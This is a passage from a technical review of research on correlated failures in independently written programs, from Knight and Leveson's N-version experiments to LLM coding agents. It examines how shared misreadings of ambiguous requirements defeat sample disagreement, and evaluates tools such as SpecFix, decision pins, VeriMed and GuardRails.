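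The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

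Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with coding agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using different agent systems didn't remove the overlap. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of the 158 pairs that came from different systems and in which both programs failed at least once.

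A single mistake probably explains most of the failures. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many programs measured the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The specification is clear on this, so asking the user a question wouldn't have helped. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle, which mattered only for values extremely close to a threshold.

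Having several programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) similarly concludes that separate versions bring some increase in reliability, but that it is hard to determine how much because their failures aren't independent.

### What an ambiguous requirement changes

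Knight and Leveson had worked hard to remove ambiguity from their specification. They rewrote it after an earlier experiment exposed problems, and students could email questions about it. If a question revealed a general flaw, they sent the answer to every student. Their result therefore shows that people share mistakes even when they work from a carefully checked specification.

An ambiguous requirement is a common cause of faults that separate development can't remove, because every version starts from the same wording. Knight and Leveson argue that versions can avoid common design faults only if the specifications are also redundant and independent. They mention an experiment with specifications in three different languages, but the same person wrote all three, so they considered the independence "syntactic only". Asking a model to paraphrase a requirement before sampling has a similar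 weakness. If the requirement doesn't specify how to handle duplicates, the paraphrase either leaves that unspecified too or adds the model's own choice.

Ambiguity also makes a requirement's difficulty, θ, depend on the user. Suppose a model returns unique elements in 99% of samples for the shared-elements requirement. Then θ is 0.01 for a user who wants unique elements and 0.99 for one who wants duplicates. For the second user, ten samples will all be wrong about 90% of the time.

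### Do different models fail on different requirements?

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to versions that teams develop with different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the chances that versions from methods A and B fail on a case, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Different language models can substitute for different methods. Suppose models A and B each misread the same 10 of 100 requirements every time they are sampled. If A's ten are also B's ten, adding model B doesn't help. If the models share only one misreading, both are wrong on 1% of the requirements, as they would be on average if their errors were independent. If they share none, their errors have negative covariance, and every misreading causes a disagreement between the models.

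Wei and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence that real models differ in this way. They drew six programs for each easy LiveCodeBench problem and looked at the problems with at least three incorrect programs. At least five of the six programs behaved identically and incorrectly on 31% of these problems when all six came from GLM4-9B, 49% when all six came from Qwen3-8B, and 6% when three came from each model.

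Part of this drop follows from the design. With three programs from each model, five can form a wrong cluster only if both models make the same mistake. The mixed batches also include problems that one model solves and the other doesn't. Both effects still help in deciding when to ask a question, because programs from a single model that is consistently wrong would show no disagreement.

Wei and colleagues calculate semantic entropy from the pooled programs and split it into the average entropy within each model and the disagreement between models. If one model's programs always return unique elements and another's always keep duplicates, only the disagreement between models is above zero. If both models' programs always return unique elements, both parts are zero.

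The next table shows how pooling changed the correlation between entropy and the share of hidden tests passed, where a value closer to -1 is better. For three models, it also shows the share of correct programs that a developer could accept while accepting no more than 5% of the incorrect ones. The total number of programs was always 12.

| Model | Added model | Correlation, alone | Correlation, pooled | Correct programs accepted, alone | Correct programs accepted, pooled |
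|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | -0.67 | -0.74 | 39.6% | 72.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | -0.60 | -0.71 | 40.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | -0.67 | -0.70 | 18.0% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | -0.69 | -0.70 | | |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | -0.68 | -0.67 | | |

The correlation improved most when the two models came from different families. Adding a smaller model from the same family helped less, and for gpt-oss-120B it didn't help. These results concern incorrect code in general, and most failures on competition problems are probably coding errors, so the gain for misread requirements could be larger or smaller.

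Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They tested 12 models on 224 competition problems with precise descriptions, and measured how much a majority vote improved on a single program. The vote achieved 24% of the gain that would have been possible if programs failed independently when it used five programs from one model, and 44% when it used programs from different models.

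Varying the prompt made almost no difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Mixing programming languages helped only a little. The best pair of models reached 97% reliability, while the strongest model, GPT-OSS, reached 98% on its own.

However, a majority vote succeeds only if most programs are right, whereas a check for disagreement needs only one dissenting program to trigger a question. On a problem that asks which values on a grid are connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, although most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size and ignored how the values were arranged. Voting among such programs is of little use. Their different outputs would reveal that something was wrong, but the resulting question might still miss the underlying misunderstanding.

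### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Outside programming, different models often give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On a second set of questions, pairs from a group of 349 models did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

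Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

In Nogueira and colleagues' study of code, by contrast, the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The study counted failures on the same tests, whether or not the outputs matched. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, which is closer to counting shared misreadings, but multiple-choice questions offer only a few ways to be wrong. So it is unclear whether more capable models will share more misreadings of written requirements.

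Mixing models may reveal more shared misreadings, but it may also lead to more unnecessary questions. In Yang and colleagues' Orchid benchmark, programs from different models conflicted almost as often on clear requirements as on ambiguous ones.

### The gift card

Several models can also agree on a reading that the requirement's writer didn't intend. In *FCP* (Shashank, 2026), language models translated written requests into formal rules so that software could check code against them. Two "formalizers", both running Claude Opus 5.5, worked separately on each request. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 then wrote code from the request alone.

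One request described a gift card with a $500 limit and a $5 bonus for loading $100 or more. The program had to reject "a load that would take it over" the limit. If a customer loads $495.01 onto an empty card, the load fits, but the bonus brings the balance to $500.01. On the literal reading, which Shashank used as the standard, the program must accept this load and let the bonus take the balance over the limit. Both formalizers and all three models counted the bonus toward the limit and rejected the load.

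The three programs returned identical outputs on all 64,576 calls that Shashank compared, and each passed the tests its own model had written. FCP certified a violation in all three, and these were its only false certifications in ten coding tasks.

It is debatable whether this was a misreading. The literal reading makes two rules contradict each other, and many shops would probably prefer the models' reading, which lets both hold. But a shop that wanted to accept the load and reduce the bonus would have received the wrong program, with no disagreement among the samples to reveal the error.

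Shashank planted a contradiction in each of the ten tasks, and in nine of them all three models resolved it the same way. For example, one request was to leave the last four digits of a card number visible but never show more than a quarter of the digits. For a 12-digit number, all three programs showed three digits. The models chose differently only in the task about a checkout function. All the models came from one company, so models from several companies might have disagreed more often.

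The models' written replies were often more informative than their code. Their summaries mentioned the contradiction in 25 of 30 cases, a warning that comparing only the programs would miss.

In a separate test on four hardware designs, disagreement between formalizers was a more reliable sign of error than agreement was of correctness. All 45 disagreements reflected a real error by at least one formalizer, but in two of the 11 agreements the formalizers shared a wrong reading.

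After seeing the gift-card failure, Shashank added a third formalizer and told it to adopt a reading the first two hadn't chosen. This removed all three false certifications but also withheld 12 of 87 correct ones. The third formalizer used the same model family, so the different instruction exposed the problem, not a different model.

### When programs share a definition

Programs can also inherit a misreading from existing code. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes software that counted the objects for which two satellite catalogues disagreed about whether the object was still in orbit. A Python program and a set of database queries both gave 932, but the correct figure was about 220. Both used the same list of status codes for objects that had left orbit, and treated every other code, including the one for docking, as "still in orbit". Separate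 teams can at least interpret a shared specification differently, but the shared list made these two programs classify every code the same way.

Rovai then showed the faulty code to three Claude models and asked for a second way to calculate the figure. In most trials, the prompt also included an instruction to make it independent or not to share code. Of 75 programs, 72 again gave 932. Adding the catalogue's definitions of the codes to the prompt hardly helped, since 29 of the 30 programs written with them gave the same wrong figure.

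The experiment covers one task and one family of models, but coding agents often work under similar conditions. If an existing mailing-list service removes duplicates, agents that read its code may all remove them in a new feature too, even if they run on different models.

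## What can expose a misreading that every sample shares?

If all ten samples return unique elements and the user wanted duplicates, comparing the samples can't reveal the mistake. The requirement's own examples, a pair of programs written to differ, a translation into logic, or the user may supply the missing information. A second model supplies it only if its programs reflect a different reading of the requirement.

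### Examples that the samples contradict

Many requirements include a worked example, and a program that fails it is wrong however many other samples agree with that program. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a task where a program must take a list of connections between nodes in a graph and remove all those "that repeat between the same nodes". This could mean removing every copy of a repeated connection or keeping only the first. In the requirement's example, [(1,2),(2,3),(2,1)] should become [(2,3)], so the program must remove both copies of the connection between 1 and 2.

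DeepSeek-V3 generated 20 programs from a prompt that included this example. All 20 kept the first copy and returned [(1,2),(2,3)]. Their semantic entropy was zero, so ClarifyGPT would not have asked a clarifying question, but running any of the programs on the example would have exposed the mistake.

Jia and colleagues' tool, SpecFix, uses such examples to rewrite the requirement without asking the user. It relies on a measure called example consistency, which is the share of the examples that a program passes, averaged over the samples. In the graph task, example consistency is 0. SpecFix works as follows:

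1. The model extracts the examples from the requirement, writes test inputs and samples 20 programs. SpecFix groups the programs into behavioral clusters.
2. If entropy is 0 and example consistency is 1, SpecFix leaves the requirement alone.
3. Otherwise, it looks for a program to aim for. If at least one cluster passes every example, it picks the largest such cluster. If none does, the model repairs a program from the largest cluster, using the examples that the program failed.
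4. The model then sees the selected program next to the rejected ones, with their outputs. It has to find the wording that allowed both behaviors and revise it so that only the selected behavior fits. Jia and colleagues call this contrastive specification inference.
5. SpecFix samples 20 programs from the new wording, and keeps it if entropy has fallen and example consistency has risen. It makes up to three attempts.

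A HumanEval task illustrates the first route in step 3. The function should swap the case of all letters and replace each vowel with the letter two places later in the alphabet. Only 2 of DeepSeek-V3's 20 programs swapped the case of vowels as well as consonants, but those two passed both examples and the other 18 passed neither. SpecFix therefore used the minority's interpretation. Its rewrite of the task description separated the two operations with the word "Additionally", and all the new programs were correct.

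An MBPP task needed the repair route. It asks for the surface area of a square pyramid with a given base edge and "height", and its example gives 33 for the inputs 3 and 4. All 20 programs used 4 as the vertical distance from the base to the tip and returned about 34.6. The repaired program used 4 as the slant height, measured up the middle of a triangular face, and returned 3² + 2 × 3 × 4 = 33. SpecFix changed "height" to "slant height" in the requirement, and again every new program was correct.

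The tool can't be following the rule in step 5 exactly. In the graph and pyramid tasks, all the programs agreed, so entropy was already zero and couldn't fall. The tool presumably accepts a rewrite that leaves entropy at zero, since otherwise it would reject every repair of a shared misreading.

### How much do the examples help?

The conference version, *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*, tests SpecFix with four models from 2024 on three benchmarks and compares it with two simpler methods. In one, a model judges whether the requirement is ambiguous and, if so, rewrites it to fit the most likely reading. The other, ClarifyGPT-auto, uses ClarifyGPT's questions but answers them from the examples in the requirement instead of the hidden tests. The table shows pass@1 averaged over the four models.

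| Requirement given to the model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% | 78.1% | 32.0% |
| Rewritten by a model alone | 82.4% | 76.7% | 31.3% |
| With ClarifyGPT-auto's answers | 84.2% | 78.0% | 31.9% |
| Rewritten by SpecFix | 88.8% | 80.9% | 35.5% |

ClarifyGPT-auto made almost no difference, whereas ClarifyGPT with a simulated user had gained 7 to 10 points on HumanEval and MBPP. The models here are stronger and had less room to improve, but the contrast strengthens the suspicion that much of the earlier gain came from the tests. On the vowel task, where the pass rate fell from 10% to zero, ClarifyGPT-auto asked five questions. Four were irrelevant, and it answered the relevant one inconclusively.

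SpecFix gains an average of 3.7 points in this table, slightly less than the 4.09 in the paper's summary. Some of that gain probably has little to do with ambiguity. SpecFix rewrote 66% to 82% of the LiveCodeBench problems, depending on the model, which is more than are likely to be ambiguous. A program that fails an example may just have a bug, in which case the "repaired" requirement works as a hint for solving the problem. The comparison also lacks a method that only discards samples that fail the examples, so it doesn't show how much the rewriting adds.

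### Why lower entropy isn't enough

SpecFix is designed to lower entropy and raise example consistency, and raising example consistency contributes more. In an experiment with GPT-4o on HumanEval+, Jia and colleagues found that lowering entropy alone improved pass@1 by 0.9%, raising example consistency alone improved it by 4.2%, and doing both improved it by 6.8%. These percentages appear to be relative, since the full gain was 5.6 points. The conference version repeats the comparison with all four models and three benchmarks. Leaving out the examples lowered pass@1 by 2.2 points on average, and leaving out entropy lowered it by 0.9.

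The shared-elements requirement shows why reducing entropy is a poor goal by itself. Without outside information, a tool can only follow the largest cluster. Here that cluster is the six invented samples that return unique elements, so the tool would add "each listed once" to the requirement. Nearly all new samples would then return unique elements, and entropy would fall from 0.90 to almost zero.

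That is an improvement if the user wanted unique elements, but if the user wanted duplicates, the share of correct programs drops from 30% to zero, and the disagreement that could have prompted a question disappears. The written requirement now contains the misreading too, so other models and programmers will follow it.

Siding with the majority still helps on average, because the majority is right more often than not. But ClarifyGPT-auto's results suggest that it also eliminates some correct minority programs. With GPT-4o on MBPP+, ClarifyGPT-auto cut mean entropy from 0.19 to 0.09, but pass@1 fell from 78.2% to 77.6%, and the share of tasks with at least one correct program out of ten fell from 84.9% to 80.7%.

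Rewrites can also fit one model's interpretation of a requirement and mislead other models. When SpecFix used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 125 MBPP+ requirements, GPT-4o-mini's own pass@1 on them rose from 44.0% to 52.2%, but the other three models' pass@1 fell by 3 to 6 points. This was the worst case, and on average SpecFix's rewrites also helped other models.

Jia and colleagues report that 3.2% of SpecFix's rewrites lowered pass@1, although counts in the paper's earlier version imply about 11%. They traced most of these harmful rewrites to majority voting between clusters of similar size. They then had SpecFix defer to the user when no cluster was clearly the largest, which happened in 10.8% of rewrites. With a simulated user who knew the hidden tests, this halved the rate of harmful rewrites to 1.6%. Deferring wouldn't help when every sample shares a misreading, because one cluster would then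 be clearly the largest.

Examples can expose a shared misreading only if they include an input for which the two readings give different outputs. The examples for the shared-elements task don't, so both readings would have an example consistency of 1. SpecFix also treats the examples as correct, but 5 of the 542 HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tasks have examples that conflict with the reference solution.

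### Writing two programs that must differ

When samples don't disagree by themselves, a tool can have the model write programs that do. Mitsui starts by naming an open point, much as CONTRA starts from a question and writes programs for two answers to it. The result is a record called a decision pin:

1. The model reads the requirement and the function's signature and lists the points they leave open.
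2. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs that should differ only on that point, and proposes an input. The tool runs both programs and keeps the input only if their results differ. If they don't, the model tries again.
3. The user sees the input with both results and picks one.
4. The tool stores the name of the point, the input and the chosen result.
5. This record goes into the prompt for the real program, and the tool later runs that program on the stored input to check the result.

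For a program that computes the volume of a sphere, it might be unclear how to handle a negative radius. On the input -2, one throwaway program raises an error and the other returns -33.51, so the tool keeps the input. It would reject 3.5, because both programs return the same volume.

Step 2 is the important difference from ClarifyGPT and TiCoder. Even if every sample for the shared-elements requirement returned unique elements, the model could still write a program that keeps duplicates when told to. The user would then see two outputs, [1] and [1,1], for the input ([1,1,2],[1,1,3]).

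Running the programs matters because models are better at naming a point the requirements leave open than at finding an input that reveals it. One of Mitsui's examples is a function that finds the smallest number in a list, where the requirements don't say whether the function may change the list. A model will propose calling it on [3,1,2], but it returns 1 either way. To reveal the difference, a test also has to check the list after the call.

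Mitsui tested this on 40 tasks derived from MBPP. Each task has one known open point and two reference programs meant to differ only on that point.

| Tasks out of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model found an input that separates the reference programs | 37 (92.5%) | 37 (92.5%) |
| The tool kept the input, and it still separates them if all errors count as one result | 35 (87.5%) | 36 (90%) |
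| It separates them on the intended point | 34 (85%) | 36 (90%) |

Listing open points with suggested inputs was enough for 77.5% to 90.0% of the tasks. Writing and running the two programs added six tasks for one model and one for the other. Both approaches compare well with the models' ordinary test suites, 42.7% of which missed the open point (31.0% to 49.5% for individual models).

Pins also changed what the models wrote. Mitsui tried them on the tasks where most of a model's samples had followed the unassigned reading. With the pin in the prompt, all 105 new programs gave the recorded result on the pinned input, but this is a weak test because the prompt contained the answer. On a second input that raised the same point, all 95 programs followed the recorded choice, compared with 90 of 95 when the prompt contained a general rule such as "invalid input must raise an exception". A rule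 that specified exactly when it applied worked as well as a pin, so the benefit seems to come from being specific.

### How decision pins fail

The two throwaway reference programs may differ on something other than the named point. One task asks for the n-th digit of a fraction and leaves open whether counting starts at zero or one. Claude Sonnet 5 found an input that separated the two programs, but only because a bug made one of them return 16 as a single digit. A check based on this input would have rejected ten programs that followed the recorded choice.

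The opposite error occurred on another task, where the recorded choice was to raise an error for negative numbers. Four programs had no code for negative numbers and crashed by accident, but they passed because Mitsui's comparison treats all errors alike. Such cases were uncommon. Over 703 programs, the pins and the benchmark's test inputs agreed on 96% to 97% of classifications, and all 24 disagreements came from three tasks. The benchmark's input was misleading in 14 of those disagreements.

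Recorded choices can also interfere with one another. In one case, a function for octagonal numbers was supposed to preserve the type of its input, so 3.5 should give 29.75. When the prompt contained this rule along with 11 others, both models wrote programs that rejected 3.5 with an error, because they treated decimals as invalid input, for which another rule required an exception. Running the program on 3.5 exposed the conflict immediately, but when Mitsui asked each model five times which existing rules conflicted with the rule about types, neither ever named the right one.

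The stored input is therefore useful even if a written rule guides the model just as well. How often such conflicts arise in practice is unknown. Mitsui tried to produce more but found too few to study, partly because the 40 tasks share no code.

### Translating the requirement into logic

A requirement whose sampled programs all agree might still produce disagreement when it is translated into another form, such as logical formulas. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood, into logical formulas. Their tool, VeriMed, samples five translations of each requirement. A solver then searches for a state of the machine that one formula allows and another forbids. The formulas differed for 12 of the 64 requirements (18.8%).

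Two of the twelve set limits for detecting air in the bloodline. The limit is 0.2 mL for a flow "in the range of 0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for a flow in the range of 200 to 400. The translations differed at a flow of exactly 200, and the solver returned that value. Test inputs could easily miss this value, but a solver covers every state that the formulas can describe.

Logic may also help because a formula can leave a choice open, while a program has to return something for every input it accepts. For the shared-elements requirement, one formula might state only that the result contains exactly the values found in both lists, which allows both [1] and [1,1] for ([1,1,2],[1,1,3]). If another translation adds that no value may repeat, the two formulas differ, even if every sampled program returns unique elements. A solver could also check a single formula for inputs that allow more than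 one result, which would require no disagreement between samples, but VeriMed doesn't include such a check.

This is a plausible reason to expect formulas to reveal more, but the study can't confirm it because Hall and Eiers didn't sample any programs. The same 12 requirements might have produced disagreeing programs too. They also didn't measure whether the formulas matched what the requirements' writers meant. Some of the 12 disagreements may be translation errors, and the 52 requirements without disagreement may include shared misreadings, like that of the gift-card rule, which two separate translations got wrong in the same way. Mitsui still considers the result a serious challenge, because the case for constructing contrasts rests on evidence that sampled programs often agree when they shouldn't, and that may be true only of code.

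Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It lists 14 different encodings for one requirement, which can't come from five samples. It reports that only 44.0% of all pairs of translations agreed, but if 52 of 64 requirements had no disagreement, the figure should be at least 81%.

VeriMed next gives the model the states on which the formulas differ, and the model rewrites the requirement until all the translations agree. They eventually agreed for all 12 requirements, but this step has the same problem as lowering entropy, because the translations can agree on the wrong reading. One requirement originally had a pump deliver an anticoagulant, which stops blood from clotting, "at the set rate or set volume". The rewrite changed this to "at exactly the set rate" and omitted the volume. VeriMed shows the final wording to the user, who would have to notice the omission. Asking the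 user about the rate and the volume before rewriting would be safer.

### Showing the user one unusual case

The simplest remedy for a shared misreading is to show the user what the program does, even when all the samples agree. For the shared-elements requirement, a tool could display ([1,1,2],[1,1,3]) with the result [1]. For the mixed-list task from MBPP, it could display [3, 7.5, "a"] with the result 7.5. A user who wanted duplicates kept, or only integers considered, would probably notice the mistake at once.

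Richter and Papadakis's results for GPT-4.1-mini imply that a user who checked one output whenever all ten samples agreed would check about two outputs for each wrong program they caught on the vague MBPP tasks, and about seven on the ambiguous HumanEval tasks. These are best cases because they assume that every displayed input reveals the mistake. If only half did, the user would check twice as many outputs for each wrong program caught.

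Nandan and Kumar built a system that works this way. It writes one program, generates inputs for it with a language model and symbolic execution, and shows the user each input with the program's output. The user accepts the output or corrects it, and the model revises the program once if necessary. They tested the system on six short tasks with 2 to 16 reasonable readings each. In each run, they chose one reading as the target and gave feedback that matched it.

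| Task | Other readings that the inputs ruled out | Final program correct |
|---|---|---|
| Index of the smallest digit in a string | 100% | 100% |
| Minimum frequency in a list | 100% | 93.3% |
| Number of digits in a number | 100% | 50% |
| Number of integers between a and b | 99.7% | 95% |
| Smallest even value | 98.2% | 61% |
| First vowel in a string | 94.1% | 0% |

Finding revealing inputs was mostly easy, even though the system never compared samples. The model used the feedback less reliably. When the target was to count only the distinct digits in a number, the feedback contradicted the ordinary reading, but all 25 final programs still counted every digit. A tool therefore has to run the final program on the user's corrected examples, as a decision pin allows, to check that the model followed them.

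The vowel task failed for a different reason. The target was the first vowel in the order a, e, i, o, u, but the most natural reading is the vowel that occurs first in the string. The inputs ruled out 94% of the alternative readings, but they separated the target from this one in only 12% of runs. Ruling out the others helped little because the model was most likely to follow this one.

### Choosing the case to show

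An ordinary input such as ([1,2,3],[2,3,4]) would only falsely reassure the user, so a tool needs a way to find unusual ones. *GuardRails* (Pawagi and Kumar, 2023) starts from up to ten programs suggested by GitHub Copilot and makes small changes to their code to create variants that behave differently. It discards programs that fail the requirement's examples, then looks for inputs on which the remaining programs disagree. It also records inputs that make a program crash. It shows the user each input with the output left blank.

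This can work even if all the original programs agree. Suppose every sample loops through the first list and skips values it has already collected. A variant without the skipping step keeps duplicates, so an input with repeated values separates it from the original. But if every sample converts both lists to sets, no small change to the code will keep duplicates, and the tool is likely to miss the ambiguity about whether to keep them. Many variants will also just be bugs that lead to unnecessary questions.

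On 15 functions with known ambiguities, GuardRails found an average of 69% of the ambiguous kinds of input from the function's signature alone, and 93% when it also had a description and several examples. Copilot's chat feature, when asked to write unit tests, found 49% and 68% respectively. These are the best results from five runs, so a single run would probably find fewer.

Inputs can also come from a generator that has no access to the programs. *DatalogBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing programs in the logic-based query language Datalog, used such a generator to produce 499 additional inputs and reran 3,434 programs that had already passed its tests. On the new inputs, 116 programs gave outputs that differed from a reference program's. Inspection showed that only 6 of them were wrong. In 65 cases the task didn't define the right behavior, and in the other 45 it had two readings.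 Nearly all the differences therefore concerned points that the task's author would have had to settle. A new requirement has no reference program, so the user would have to judge the outputs instead.

A user who is shown a plausible output may accept it without thinking. GuardRails avoids this by leaving the output blank, but that takes more effort. Mitsui's format shows two results side by side, which at least makes it clear that there is a choice.

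### The open point still has to occur to someone

Decision pins and unusual inputs can work even when all the samples agree, but something still has to suggest which point to test. If no example covers duplicates, the model doesn't list them as an open point, and no generated input contains any, the user will still receive the wrong program.

Mitsui's benchmark can't measure how often every sample shares a misreading. A model drafted the benchmark's open points, so they are all points that a model can recognize as open. The 92.5% success rate therefore doesn't cover choices that seem so natural to a model that it never considers an alternative. Points that depend on the user's circumstances, such as a shop's policy on gift cards, may be especially easy to miss.

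The question a model is asked makes a large difference to what it finds. Mitsui gave models a requirement with its finished program and tests, and asked where the program might differ from what the user intended. Only 4 of 30 reviews named the point that the requirement was known to leave open. When Mitsui asked the models to review the requirement for open points instead, all 30 reviews named it.

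However, those 30 reviews listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3% concerned the known gap. Keeping only points for which two programs gave different results raised the share to 37–40%. The other points weren't necessarily mistakes, since a requirement can have several real gaps, but a user may not care about most of them. At seven points per function, someone reviewing a project with 20 small functions would have about 140 points to read and could easily miss the one that matters.

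Storing the answers might reduce this burden. A user who has decided that a negative radius should raise an error shouldn't have to decide again for the next shape. But Mitsui gave the models the relevant pin directly and didn't test whether a tool could recognize that a new requirement raises a question the user has already answered. The study also had no users, so we don't know how many such choices people will make carefully before they start accepting whatever the tool shows them.
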